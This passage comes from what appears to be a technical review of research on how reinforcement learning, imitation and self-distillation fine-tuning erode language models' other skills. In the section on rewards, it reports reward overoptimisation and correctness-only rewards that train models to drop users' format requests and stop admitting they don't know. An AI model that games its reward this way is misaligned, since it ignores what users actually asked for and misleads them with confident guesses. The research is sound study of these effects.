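This argument doesn't fit GRPO, the algorithm that did best in the paper's experiments. The derivation assumes the advantage is the reward minus a baseline, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the variance. The squared advantages therefore average 1 in any group whose rewards are not all equal.

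Smaller updates also slow down learning, which a developer can offset with more steps or a higher learning rate. Reward variance might therefore explain why one RL step does less damage than one SFT step, but not why RL does less damage for the same gain on the target task.

The results for REINFORCE also count against the theory. Without a baseline, the factor in the equation would be roughly $p$ instead of $p(1-p)$, making it ten times as large at 90% accuracy. Yet Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues both found that RL without a baseline usually preserved old skills well.

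Neither Chen and colleagues nor Shenfeld and colleagues tested exactly what Lai and colleagues proposed. Chen and colleagues describe the proposal as a claim about a particular advantage estimate, and Shenfeld and colleagues describe it as a claim about learning from negative examples. A direct test would change the variance of the reward and keep the source of the answers the same. Lai and colleagues came closest when they removed questions on which the model never earned a meaningful reward. Removing them should raise the average variance, and forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. But the filter also discarded about half of the training data and lowered the final accuracy, so the result is hard to interpret.

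A model trained with ReMax lost 12 points on MMLU-Pro, which is hard for both sides to explain because ReMax trains on the model's own current answers and subtracts a baseline. When the model answered directly instead of reasoning first, its score rose by one point, so the loss may partly reflect a change in how it reasons or formats its answers. Still, training on its own answers did not reliably protect the model.

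### A simulation with two peaks

RL usually does less damage than imitation, which seems to contradict a common intuition about KL divergence. Imitation minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$, while RL with a KL penalty minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$. The second objective allows the model to settle on one kind of answer and abandon the rest, so one might expect RL to forget more.

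Chen and colleagues examined this in a simulation where an "answer" is just a number. The ideal model has two bell-shaped peaks: an old one at −3, which stands for existing knowledge and holds 75% of the probability, and a new one at 3.5, which stands for the target task. They measured how much of the old peak the model $\pi_\theta$ still covers:

$$S_{\text{old}} = \frac{1}{0.75}\int \min\{0.75\,p_{\text{old}}(y),\ \pi_\theta(y)\}\,dy$$

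They measured coverage of the new peak in the same way and stopped training when it had risen by 0.9.

If the model is a single bell curve that starts near the old peak, the intuition is correct, and RL lost more of the old coverage (0.70) than imitation did (0.64). One curve can't sit on two distant peaks, so it has to leave the old one to learn the new task. Imitation widens the curve as it moves towards the new data, which keeps some probability near the old peak. The curve trained by RL stays narrower because RL heavily penalizes putting probability in the empty space between the peaks.

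The result reverses if the model starts with two peaks of its own, a large one near the old peak and a small one at 0.5. RL moves the small peak to the new task and leaves the large one almost unchanged. Imitation first stretches the small peak and then draws probability away from the large one, losing 0.12 of the old coverage. Imitation tends to cover everything in its training data, but those samples come only from the new peak, so training does nothing to preserve the old one.

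A language model can already answer in many different ways, so the version with two peaks is probably more realistic. But its result depends on the learning rate. Imitation used a rate 15 times RL's, and at RL's rate it failed to learn the new task. Chen and colleagues tried no rates in between, so imitation might have learned the task with less forgetting at a moderate rate. RL also began to forget when they moved the new task further from the model's small peak.

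The simulation has no prompts either. Its old and new answers share one probability distribution, so making the new answers more likely makes the old ones less likely. In a language model, raising the probability of an answer to a chemistry question doesn't directly lower the probability of its answers to a request for code. The simulation therefore shows that RL can preserve alternative answers to the same prompt, but not how training on one prompt affects the answers to another.

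### The nearest correct model

Shenfeld and colleagues offer a more general argument for why RL drifts less. Suppose the original model answers a question wrongly with probability 0.50 and gives three right answers with probabilities 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. If we sample from it and discard the wrong answers, the right ones have probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. They prove that, of all the distributions that are always right, this one is closest to the original, as measured by the KL divergence with the new distribution as the first argument.

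The proof is short. For any distribution $q$ that is always right,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid\text{right})\big) - \ln \pi_0(\text{right})$$

The last term is the same for every such $q$, and here it equals $-\ln 0.50$, or 0.69 nats. The other term is zero only if $q$ keeps the original proportions among the right answers, so a model that does this is 0.69 nats from the original. A model that imitates a teacher who always gives the most common right answer is 1.20 nats away. If the teacher always gives the rarest one, the distance is 3.00 nats, although all three models are equally accurate.

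With rewards of 0 and 1, each RL update moves the model towards its own current answers with the wrong ones removed. The model then samples new answers, so the target changes as the model does. SFT has a fixed target, which may be close to the original model or far from it, depending on who wrote the training answers.

From this, Shenfeld and colleagues derive a theorem: RL converges to the fully correct model with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ among those the network can represent. The theorem has several assumptions:

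- The model chooses one answer from a finite set, and each answer is simply right or wrong.
- The distributions that the network can represent form an exponential family, a class with convenient geometric properties, and at least one of them is always right.
- Each round of training brings the model all the way to its current target, or misses it by errors that add up to a finite total.

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally satisfy the theorem's condition on the family of models. They also require every model in the family to give every answer some probability. No such model can always be right, so the theorem can hold only as a statement about a limit.

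The assumption of complete rounds also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses training that takes small, continuous steps instead. Without a KL penalty, the model in this analysis eventually uses only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. A common right answer gains more from each update than a rare one because the model samples it more often, and the difference grows. In the example, the model would move towards giving only the answer that started with probability 0.30, at a distance of 1.20 nats instead of 0.69. With even a very small penalty, long training leads back to the original proportions. Real training usually stops well before either limit, which may be why removing the penalty made so little difference in experiments.

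The theorem also minimises the divergence with the tuned model first, but in the toy experiment with digits and clothing, putting the original model first predicted forgetting slightly better. If a network could represent any distribution, the order would hardly matter. For any given accuracy below 100%, both divergences are smallest when the tuned model keeps the original proportions among right answers and among wrong ones. A real network has to compromise, so the two orders may favour different models.

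### Which strategies survive

Cheng and colleagues extend the argument to prompts outside the training data. They treat answering as choosing a strategy, such as algebra or exhaustive search, and then choosing the details of carrying it out. RL can reinforce every strategy that leads to a right answer on the training problems, while SFT reinforces only the strategies that the teacher used.

Changes on the training prompts carry over to another prompt $x'$ according to how much their internal features overlap. After long RL with a very small KL penalty, the probability of strategy $z$ on that prompt becomes

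$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(z \mid x') = \frac{\pi_0(z \mid x')}{\pi_0(\mathcal{S} \mid x')} \quad \text{for } z \in \mathcal{S}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of strategies with the most support from the training prompts, each prompt weighted by its overlap with $x'$. For SFT, the surviving strategies are those with the most support from the demonstrations.

Suppose the original model attempts a planning puzzle using algebra with probability 0.5, search with probability 0.3 and recall of a similar case with probability 0.2. It is then trained on related mathematics problems that either algebra or search can solve. After RL, it uses algebra with probability 0.625 and search with probability 0.375, so it has improved if the puzzle needs search. After SFT on demonstrations that use only algebra, it never searches, so it always fails a puzzle that needs search. But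 if the puzzle needs recall, RL also eliminates the only strategy that works.

RL protects less than this example suggests, because only the strategies with the most support remain. If algebra worked on all of the related training problems and search failed on even one, only algebra would remain in the limit. The theory also assumes that the model's internal features stay fixed, so it doesn't cover damage to the features themselves, and it requires the features of the training prompts to be independent of one another.

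Cheng and colleagues compared RL and SFT on mathematics, using Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, and reported scores on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. RL did far less damage on average, although it lowered some individual scores. Excluding CoQA, where format has a large effect, SFT lost an average of 16.5 points with Qwen and 24.1 with Gemma, while RL gained 0.5 with Qwen and lost 1.1 with Gemma. Format probably inflates the remaining SFT losses too, since both SFT models scored zero on HaluEval. The SFT learning rate was also 50 times the RL rate, and with Qwen, SFT learned far more competition mathematics, scoring 63.0 on AIME 2024 against 33.1 for RL.

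To see whether strategies had changed, the researchers had the original Qwen model and the RL model each answer 240 questions 16 times, then used another language model to sort the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits the idea that RL concentrates on some strategies at the expense of others. About 13% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 answers, though a larger sample might have included it. The analysis left out the SFT models, so the theory's main claim, that SFT eliminates useful strategies that RL would keep, has not yet been tested directly.

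The theory suggests why the same demonstrations harmed one model more than the other. After SFT, Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks and Qwen got worse on 10. A larger Qwen model had written the demonstrations, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that its strategies were closer to those the smaller Qwen model already preferred. But the Gemma model had already been instruction-trained and the Qwen model had not, so Gemma also had more to lose. Repeating the experiment with demonstrations from a Gemma model would help separate the two explanations.

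## Can imitation training be made less damaging?

In some experiments, imitation does much less damage when the model learns from demonstrations without having to copy their wording. The most direct way to do this is to have the model write its own answers (on-policy sampling) during training, as in RL, and to correct them with a demonstration instead of a reward. This has worked well in some studies and failed badly in others. One method that trains on a fixed set of texts preserved old skills almost as well as RL. On-policy sampling therefore seems useful, but it doesn't guarantee that old skills survive and may not be necessary.

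### How self-distillation works

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to match the probabilities of another (the teacher). Self-distillation uses the same model in both roles, and relies on the ability of language models to pick up a task from an example in the prompt. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, call their version self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). The teacher's prompt contains a question, an expert's demonstration and a request to answer in its own way. The student's prompt contains only the question. Each training step has four parts:

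1. The student writes an answer $y$ to the question $x$.
2. At every token of that answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token, given the demonstration $c$.
3. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights $\bar\theta$ move slightly towards the student's weights $\theta$.

In the version that worked best, the loss for a sampled answer is

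$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The demonstration affects training only through the teacher's probabilities, so the student never has to reproduce the expert's text. For this to help, the teacher must be good at the task and still close to the original model. On a test of tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right call 42% of the time without demonstrations and 100% of the time with them. The teacher was also closer to the original model than a model trained by SFT was, with KL(teacher ‖ original) at 0.68 nats and KL(SFT ‖ original) at 1.26.

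Shenfeld and colleagues then trained this model on three tasks and averaged the off-target loss over six benchmarks. Each cell gives the target gain and then the off-target loss, in points:

| Method | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.1 / 12.1 | 20.3 / 9.5 | 5.4 / 5.3 |
| SFT, then repair | 33.9 / 5.3 | 20.2 / 1.8 | 5.5 / 2.9 |
| SDFT | 38.1 / 1.0 | 27.7 / 0.1 | 10.1 / 0.1 |

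The repair stage trains the tuned model to match the original on general prompts, again using answers written by the tuned model. SDFT gained more than either alternative on every task and lost less. After training on chemistry, the IFEval score fell from 74.3 to 66.8 with SDFT and to 35.3 with SFT. A fourth method, which reweights the tokens in the SFT loss, did less damage than SFT but more than SDFT.

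The researchers chose each method's settings solely by its accuracy on the new task, so a gentler SFT run might have damaged unrelated skills less. It would probably also have improved less on the new task, where SDFT had already improved more than SFT.

SDFT uses about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes four times as long. It also needs a capable model. On chemistry, a 3-billion-parameter model learned less with SDFT than with SFT, while a 14-billion-parameter model scored seven points higher with SDFT. The method also had trouble teaching a model to write out its reasoning if it did not already do so, as expected when the teacher stays close to the student.

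### A second test of self-distillation

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared SFT and SDFT with their own method, gold-conditioned distillation (GCD). Like SDFT, GCD uses a teacher that has the demonstration in its prompt, but it compares the teacher's and student's token probabilities on the demonstration's text instead of on the student's answer. The student can then learn from the teacher's full set of probabilities without sampling an answer. If SDFT does less damage only because its targets spread probability over several tokens instead of giving a single correct one, GCD should do just as little damage.

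They tested tool use and LiveNews, a set of 400 questions about events after the models' training ended. The off-target loss is an average over five benchmarks:

| Model and task | SFT | SDFT | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, tool use | 26.8 / 4.7 | 21.7 / 2.7 | 32.3 / 4.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, tool use | 26.8 / 5.0 | 24.8 / 1.6 | 35.1 / 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tool use | 13.4 / 2.0 | −17.5 / 0.0 | 14.4 / 1.2 |
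| Qwen3 8B, tool use | 7.2 / 2.8 | 8.3 / 4.5 | 9.3 / 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LiveNews | 35.3 / 7.0 | 8.8 / 4.7 | 36.5 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, LiveNews | 34.5 / 7.3 | 6.8 / 4.5 | 37.8 / 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LiveNews | 48.0 / 5.5 | 5.5 / 0.8 | 45.5 / 4.1 |

GCD usually taught the task better than SFT, but it damaged other skills nearly as much, so soft targets alone give little protection. Where the teacher spread its probability over several possible next tokens, SFT raised the probability of the demonstrated token from 0.10 to 0.94, and GCD raised it nearly as far, to 0.86.

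SDFT did the least damage in six of the seven rows, but in most of them the model also learned less. The best evidence for SDFT is Qwen3 4B on tool use, where it gained nearly as much as SFT and did a third of the damage. With Qwen3 8B it did more damage than SFT, mainly because IFEval fell from 40.8 to 17.1. The Llama model got worse at tool use, the task it was being trained on, and repeated runs with five random seeds gave the same result.

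Zhu and colleagues tried five or six learning rates per model on LiveNews, between 0.00002 and 0.0003, to check whether a poor rate explained SDFT's weak results. The best rate improved accuracy only marginally, and GCD still scored higher than every SDFT run. For these runs, they recorded only accuracy on the news questions, so the sweep does not show how the off-target loss changed with the rate. The sweep also left out tool use and the lower rates, down to 0.000005, that Shenfeld and colleagues had tried.

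The failure on news contrasts with the first paper's result, where SDFT answered 89% of questions about 2025 natural disasters correctly and SFT 80%. The teacher's prompt there included a whole encyclopedia article as well as the answer, and with the article alone SDFT's accuracy fell to 75%. The LiveNews teacher had only a short answer. On-policy data is a poor source of facts the model lacks, because a student with no information about an event writes a wrong answer, and the teacher then has to provide a useful training signal partway through it.

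### When the teacher and student drift together

*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) tested self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which is closely related to SDFT. In SDPO, the teacher's prompt contains a solution known to be correct. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn, and averaged its scores on ten tests after each stage. The teacher either stayed frozen within each stage or moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step.

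| After training on | GRPO | SDPO, frozen teacher | SDPO, moving teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics | 64.5 | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| Science | 66.9 | 67.0 | 55.3 |
| Tool use | 69.1 | 59.0 | 0.1 |
| Programming | 69.9 | 52.6 | 0.0 |

SDPO with a frozen teacher learned faster than GRPO at first, gaining 23.7 points on competition mathematics in the first stage compared with GRPO's 12.0. But by the end, its tool-use score had fallen from 48.9 to 9.9, even though tool use was one of the four training tasks.

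With the moving teacher, the model ended up repeating the formatting command that marks a final answer in mathematics. A feedback loop could have caused this. The student writes the command too often, the teacher picks up the habit because its weights follow the student's, and training on the teacher's probabilities then reinforces the habit in the student. Leaving a random 75% of tokens out of the loss slowed the collapse but did not prevent it. The average after the third stage was 23.5 instead of 0.1.

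In a second model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, SDPO was hardly better than imitation (SFT). After mathematics training, the model's average score fell from 51.6 to 34.9 with SDPO and to 34.1 with SFT, while GRPO raised it to 53.6. SDPO also lowered the model's score in competition mathematics, so this was more a failed training run than a trade of old skills for new ones.

The paper also offers a theoretical reason why self-distillation might drift more than RL. Let $P_B$ be the distribution of answers that the teacher's token probabilities would produce, and let $Q^\dagger$ be the distribution closest to the original model that is right equally often. Then

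$$\mathrm{KL}(P_B\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(Q^\dagger\,\|\,\pi_0) + \mathrm{KL}(P_B\,\|\,Q^\dagger)$$

The last term is the extra drift from changing the original model's relative probabilities among the right answers or among the wrong ones. In the earlier example, three right answers had probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. If the teacher's prompt includes the least likely of these, the teacher might give them probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The extra drift is then about 1.0 nats.

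The equation is correct, but it holds for any target, including the text that SFT imitates, and it does not give the size of the extra term. It also compares the teacher with an ideal that real RL only approximates. In the experiments, SDPO changed the weights and answers more than GRPO did, but its learning rate was ten times GRPO's, which could explain much of the drift and perhaps some of the collapse.

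### Targets from the model's own training history

Khan and colleagues avoid sampling during the final training run. Their method, trajectory-mixed supervision (TMS), begins with an ordinary SFT run that saves ten checkpoints. Each checkpoint generates an answer to every training prompt. A fresh copy of the original model is then trained by SFT. For each example, the training target is the reference answer with probability 0.25 and otherwise the answer of a randomly chosen checkpoint. The method requires no reward or correctness check for the checkpoint answers.

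They compared TMS with SFT on answers from a larger model, from the original model and from the end of the first SFT run. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, averaged over six training tasks, with the loss measured on the tasks not used for training:

| Source of the answers | Target gain | Off-target loss | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 13.3 | 39.2 | 42.7 |
| Original model | 10.2 | 29.3 | 51.8 |
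| End of the first SFT run | 12.2 | 35.1 | 45.2 |
| Ten checkpoints (TMS) | 13.9 | 2.3 | 79.2 |
| Current model (GRPO) | 13.9 | 1.9 | 80.2 |

The original model scored 80.5 on ARC-Challenge. Training that reused the model's own answers still caused heavy losses. Chen and colleagues likewise found that a model's own answers protect old skills better if it generates new ones each epoch. The TMS result is more surprising, because TMS fixes its texts before the final run and takes a quarter of its targets from another model.

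Khan and colleagues attribute the protection to targets that stay near the model as it learns. But TMS picks its checkpoints at random, so the model may receive a late checkpoint's answer at the start of training and an early one's at the end. Another of their tests also fits this explanation poorly. Using only roughly the last third of the checkpoints gave an off-target loss of 2.0 points, slightly lower than with all ten, while using the final model alone gave a loss of 35.1 points. Checkpoints so close together in training probably don't differ enough to explain that gap.

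The variety of answers may matter more than the age of the checkpoints that produced them. TMS gives the model several answers to the same question, while the other SFT runs repeat one. Training on ten different answers from a single checkpoint would test this and show whether the first SFT run is needed.

### Using the tuned model's answer as context

SFT-as-context leaves the damaged model as it is. The tuned model answers a question first, and the original model then receives the question, that answer and an instruction to treat it as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. The original model writes the final reply. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 19 pairs of original and tuned models, trained for mathematics, programming or estimating the nutrients in a meal. A selection of their average scores:

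| Test | Original | SFT | SFT-as-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| IFEval, mathematics models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| School mathematics in several languages | 90.6 | 50.2 | 87.5 |
| Replying in the user's language, nutrition models | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |
| Noticing that a prompt is not about food | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

Ordinary SFT lowered general-skill scores by an average of 33.2 points. SFT-as-context closed 94.2% of that gap and kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning. Without the two nutrition tests, the average drop from ordinary SFT would be about 24 points. The models in those two tests had learned to treat every prompt as a question about food, even giving a carbohydrate value for "Hello, world!".

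When Tang and colleagues gave the tuned nutrition models their own answers as context, the models replied in the user's language only 1.3% of the time, so a second look at the answer is not enough by itself. The repair comes from the original weights, so it does little to explain why SFT does damage. It also requires keeping two models and running both for every question. However, it supports the premise of SDFT, since the original model could take the useful content from an answer without adopting its format or language.

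### How far the on-policy explanation holds

Comparing SDFT with GCD is the most direct test of on-policy data, because both use a teacher with the demonstration in its prompt and differ mainly in whether they train on the student's own text, as SDFT does. On tool use, SDFT did less damage to other skills than GCD in three of four models. It also improved the target skill less in all four, so some of the protection may come from learning less. Shenfeld and colleagues' results are stronger evidence that on-policy data helps, because SDFT improved the target skill more than SFT and did less damage to other skills.

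On-policy sampling is not enough to prevent damage if the teacher pushes the student in a bad direction. SDPO trained on the student's own answers at every step and still collapsed, while GRPO did not. On-policy sampling may not be necessary either, since TMS nearly matched GRPO with text written in advance. Off-policy answers are therefore unlikely to be harmful merely because another model, or an earlier version of the student, wrote them. Repeating a single answer to each question may be a large part of the problem, but none of these experiments varied that alone.

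## When does reinforcement learning damage other skills?

Reinforcement learning usually does less damage than imitation, but it can still make a model worse at things the reward doesn't cover. The clearest losses occur when the reward encourages the opposite behaviour, for example when a model gets no reward for admitting that it doesn't know. Skills that the reward simply doesn't cover often survive.

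### How a reward can trade a skill away

A reward is a single number, and training treats two answers with the same reward as equally good. For example, a prompt might ask the model to solve an equation and finish with the line "Any other questions?" One sampled answer solves the equation in 200 tokens and includes the line, while another solves it in 100 tokens and leaves the line out. A reward for correctness gives both answers 1, so it doesn't favour the one that did everything the user asked. The original GRPO formula even slightly favours the answer without the line, because it averages over the tokens of each answer, which gives each token in the shorter answer twice the weight.

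Training pushes the model harder to ignore a request if obeying it makes the model less accurate. Suppose the model samples eight answers to a prompt that asks for a closing line. Four include the line, and one of them is correct. The other four omit it, and three of them are correct. The reward depends only on correctness, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages add up to −2 for the answers with the line and 2 for those without it, so training will make the line rarer.

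More generally, let $p$ be the share of answers that obey, and let $a_{\text{obey}}$ and $a_{\text{ignore}}$ be the accuracies of the two kinds of answer. If each answer's probability changes in proportion to its current value and to how far its reward exceeds the average, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,(a_{\text{obey}} - a_{\text{ignore}})$$

A bonus $b$ for obeying adds $b$ to the bracket. In the example, any bonus above 0.5 would reverse the pressure.

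Format requests seem to make mathematics harder for models. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave 23 reasoning models the same problems with and without such requests, and 21 solved fewer problems when the requests were included.

The formula only covers prompts that appear in training. If none of them contains a format request, the reward doesn't directly affect whether the model follows such requests, and any decline in that skill must be a side effect of what the model learns on other prompts. A KL penalty measured on the same training prompts also doesn't directly constrain how the model responds to format requests.

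An older version of the problem arises when the reward measures the target itself badly. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised language models against learned reward models, using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. As the learned score rose, the larger model's score first rose and then fell, which researchers call reward overoptimisation. Even a reward that automatically checks the final answer doesn't measure anything else the user wanted.

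### Admitting that a question has no answer

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used PPO, an older RL algorithm than GRPO, to train four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0. All the problems had answers, so a refusal could never earn more than a guess.

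After training, all four models refused fewer unanswerable questions, such as word problems with a missing quantity. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

In a second run, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only a refusal earned the reward. These are the results for the same model, in percentages:

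| Test | Measure | RL | RL, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems | refused | 8 | 85 |
| Unanswerable factual questions | refused | 9 | 99 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | correct | 90 | 85 |
| MATH-500 | correct | 72 | 72 |
| AMC 2023 (competition mathematics) | correct | 57 | 50 |

Both runs used the same algorithm, so the loss of refusals came from what the training rewarded rather than from RL itself. The remedy worked less reliably in a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which still refused only 4% of the unanswerable word problems.

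The new reward can also encourage too much caution. Let $q$ be the probability that a question has no answer, as far as the model can judge, and $s$ the model's chance of solving it if it has one. A guess earns $(1-q)s$ on average and a refusal earns $q$, so refusing pays better when

$$q > \frac{s}{1+s}$$

For a problem that the model would solve 90% of the time, the threshold is 47%. For one it would solve 10% of the time, the threshold is 9%, so the model should refuse even when the problem very probably has an answer. This could explain the fall on AMC problems, but not the fall on GSM8K, whose problems are easy.

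The factual test on which the model scored 99% contained only unanswerable questions, and all the answerable tests were in mathematics. A model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%, so the 99% is not enough to support Shi and colleagues' view that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge.

Imitation can produce the same loss. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared related models on factual questions. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 questions unanswered, while a version trained by SFT on reasoning left 102 and one trained by RL left 103. The two reasoning models were no more accurate on the questions that all three attempted, scoring 10.5% (SFT) and 10.0% (RL) against the original model's 12.5%. The unanswered counts include every response from which the scoring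 program could not extract an answer, so some of the original model's apparent refusals may have been formatting failures.

Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 system card for its o3 and o4-mini models as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models. But released models differ in more than the reward used to train them, so the comparison doesn't show that RL caused the extra hallucinations.

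### Following instructions while reasoning

Fu and colleagues built MathIF to test whether reasoning models still follow instructions. It consists of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three extra requirements, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. A program checks the requirements, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets all of them. The best of the 23 models tested, Qwen3-14B, met all the requirements on 50.7% of the prompts.

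That survey doesn't show what the models could do before reasoning training, so they also trained four pretrained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. SFT used solutions from a larger reasoning model, and RL used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. A third version added a bonus of 0.1 for marking off the reasoning from the answer. These are the percentages of MathIF prompts with every requirement met:

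| Model | Original | SFT | RL | RL with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

RL lowered all four models' scores, but most of the drops were small. Out of 420 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B followed the instructions on 23 fewer after RL, and the other models on two, four and eight fewer. Only Qwen2.5-7B's drop is clearly larger than chance would produce. The models also followed few instructions before RL, so their scores had little room to fall.

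The bonus nearly restored Qwen2.5-7B's score, even though it didn't reward meeting the user's requirements. Perhaps the model could control its answer more easily when the answer was separate from its reasoning. The model also improved less at mathematics with the bonus, averaging 24.8% on the tests compared with 28.4% without it, so part of the recovery may reflect less learning.

A more specific possible explanation is the length of the reasoning. Fu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B further with RL under different limits on answer length, giving no reward to answers that exceeded the limit.

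| Limit in training | MathIF | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4 | 36.3 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9 | 40.0 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3 | 39.8 |

The model trained with the shortest limit followed the most instructions and was the worst at mathematics. The pattern is suggestive but weak, because the highest and lowest scores on MathIF differ by only 20 prompts.

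In a separate test, the researchers left the weights unchanged and repeated the requirements after a model had finished reasoning but before it wrote its answer. Qwen3-32B then met the requirements on 59.3% of prompts, up from 43.8%, while its accuracy in mathematics fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could evidently follow instructions better than its ordinary answers showed, so at least part of the problem is that it fails to use a skill it still has.

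In *ReasonIF* (2025), six reasoning models followed an average of 15.6% of instructions about their reasoning, compared with 57.3% of instructions about the final answer. None ever wrote its reasoning entirely in capitals when told to. A reward that checks only the final answer would not teach models to follow instructions about their reasoning. But the models may never have had this ability, and without scores from before the training, we can't tell whether they lost it.

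A correctness reward does not always harm instruction following. Huan and colleagues found one RL model that kept its IFEval score and another that lost 24 points. Differences in the starting model, the training data and the length of the answers may all contribute to this gap.

### A loss in one visual skill

Mathematical training can also make a model worse at locating things in images. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B by RL on visual reasoning problems, with no KL penalty. Its score on LISA, which tests whether a model can mark the part of an image that a request describes, fell from 65.1 to 57.6.

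Scores rose on seven of the remaining eight benchmarks, including one with questions from blind people about their photographs (from 50.8 to 62.5), and fell by less than a point on a text-recognition benchmark. The average over all nine rose by 6.5 points, so the average alone would have hidden the loss on the ninth.

When the researchers mixed general data into the training, the LISA score stayed at 65.2. Adding a KL penalty as well barely changed the LISA score (65.1) and lowered the score on a hard reasoning benchmark from 31.9 to 29.6. They didn't test the penalty without the general data, so the experiment doesn't show how well the penalty alone would protect other skills.

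The general data included RefCOCO, in which the model locates an object from a description. The reward depended on how well the model's chosen region overlapped the correct one, which is close to the skill that LISA tests. The result therefore supports the idea that rewarding a skill protects it, but provides less evidence about whether unrelated general data would have done the same.

Phan and colleagues suggest one reason why training for long reasoning might hurt such tasks. In another run, they rewarded the model for thinking on every task, including segmentation. Its reasoning on segmentation still shrank from several hundred characters to a few dozen or almost none, so long reasoning was apparently of little use there. This fits the idea that the reasoning-trained model had carried over an unhelpful habit, but they didn't test whether telling it to answer directly would restore the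 LISA score.

### Instruction training that left mathematics intact

A reward doesn't always harm the skills it leaves out. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to follow instructions did almost no damage to its mathematics. They used GRPO on 22,000 prompts with an average of 6.2 requirements each. A program checked length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model judged softer requirements such as style. The reward was the average of the two results, so it didn't check whether the answer to a mathematics problem was correct.

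They trained two models that had already been through SFT. Each cell gives the score before and after RL:

| Test | TULU 3 SFT | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 68.4 → 84.5 | 59.9 → 75.6 |
| GSM8K | 78.8 → 83.4 | 87.0 → 90.0 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 11.4 → 12.4 | 35.0 → 33.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 36.4 → 36.0 | 54.3 → 54.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 67.4 → 67.9 | 21.5 → 32.2 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 58.3 → 59.5 | 74.0 → 75.6 |

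The largest fall in the table is 1.4 points, on a test where the reasoning model also had the most room to fall. Both models got better at following instructions in several languages and over several turns of conversation, although the training prompts were in English and had only one turn. The gains on IFEval therefore did not come only from practicing its particular requirements.

So leaving a skill out of the reward isn't enough to damage it. In the formula above, the pressure comes from a conflict between the reward and the behaviour, and there is no obvious conflict between replying in the right style and getting the mathematics right. But reasoning training teaches models to write at length before they answer, which may interfere with short or strictly formatted replies. Peng and colleagues didn't test programming, so their results don't rule out damage there.

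### Changing only the reward

The most direct way to separate the effects of a reward's content from the effects of RL itself is to change only that content. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, using Qwen3-4B and a set of artificial logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists some facts and four possible conclusions, only one of which follows from the facts.

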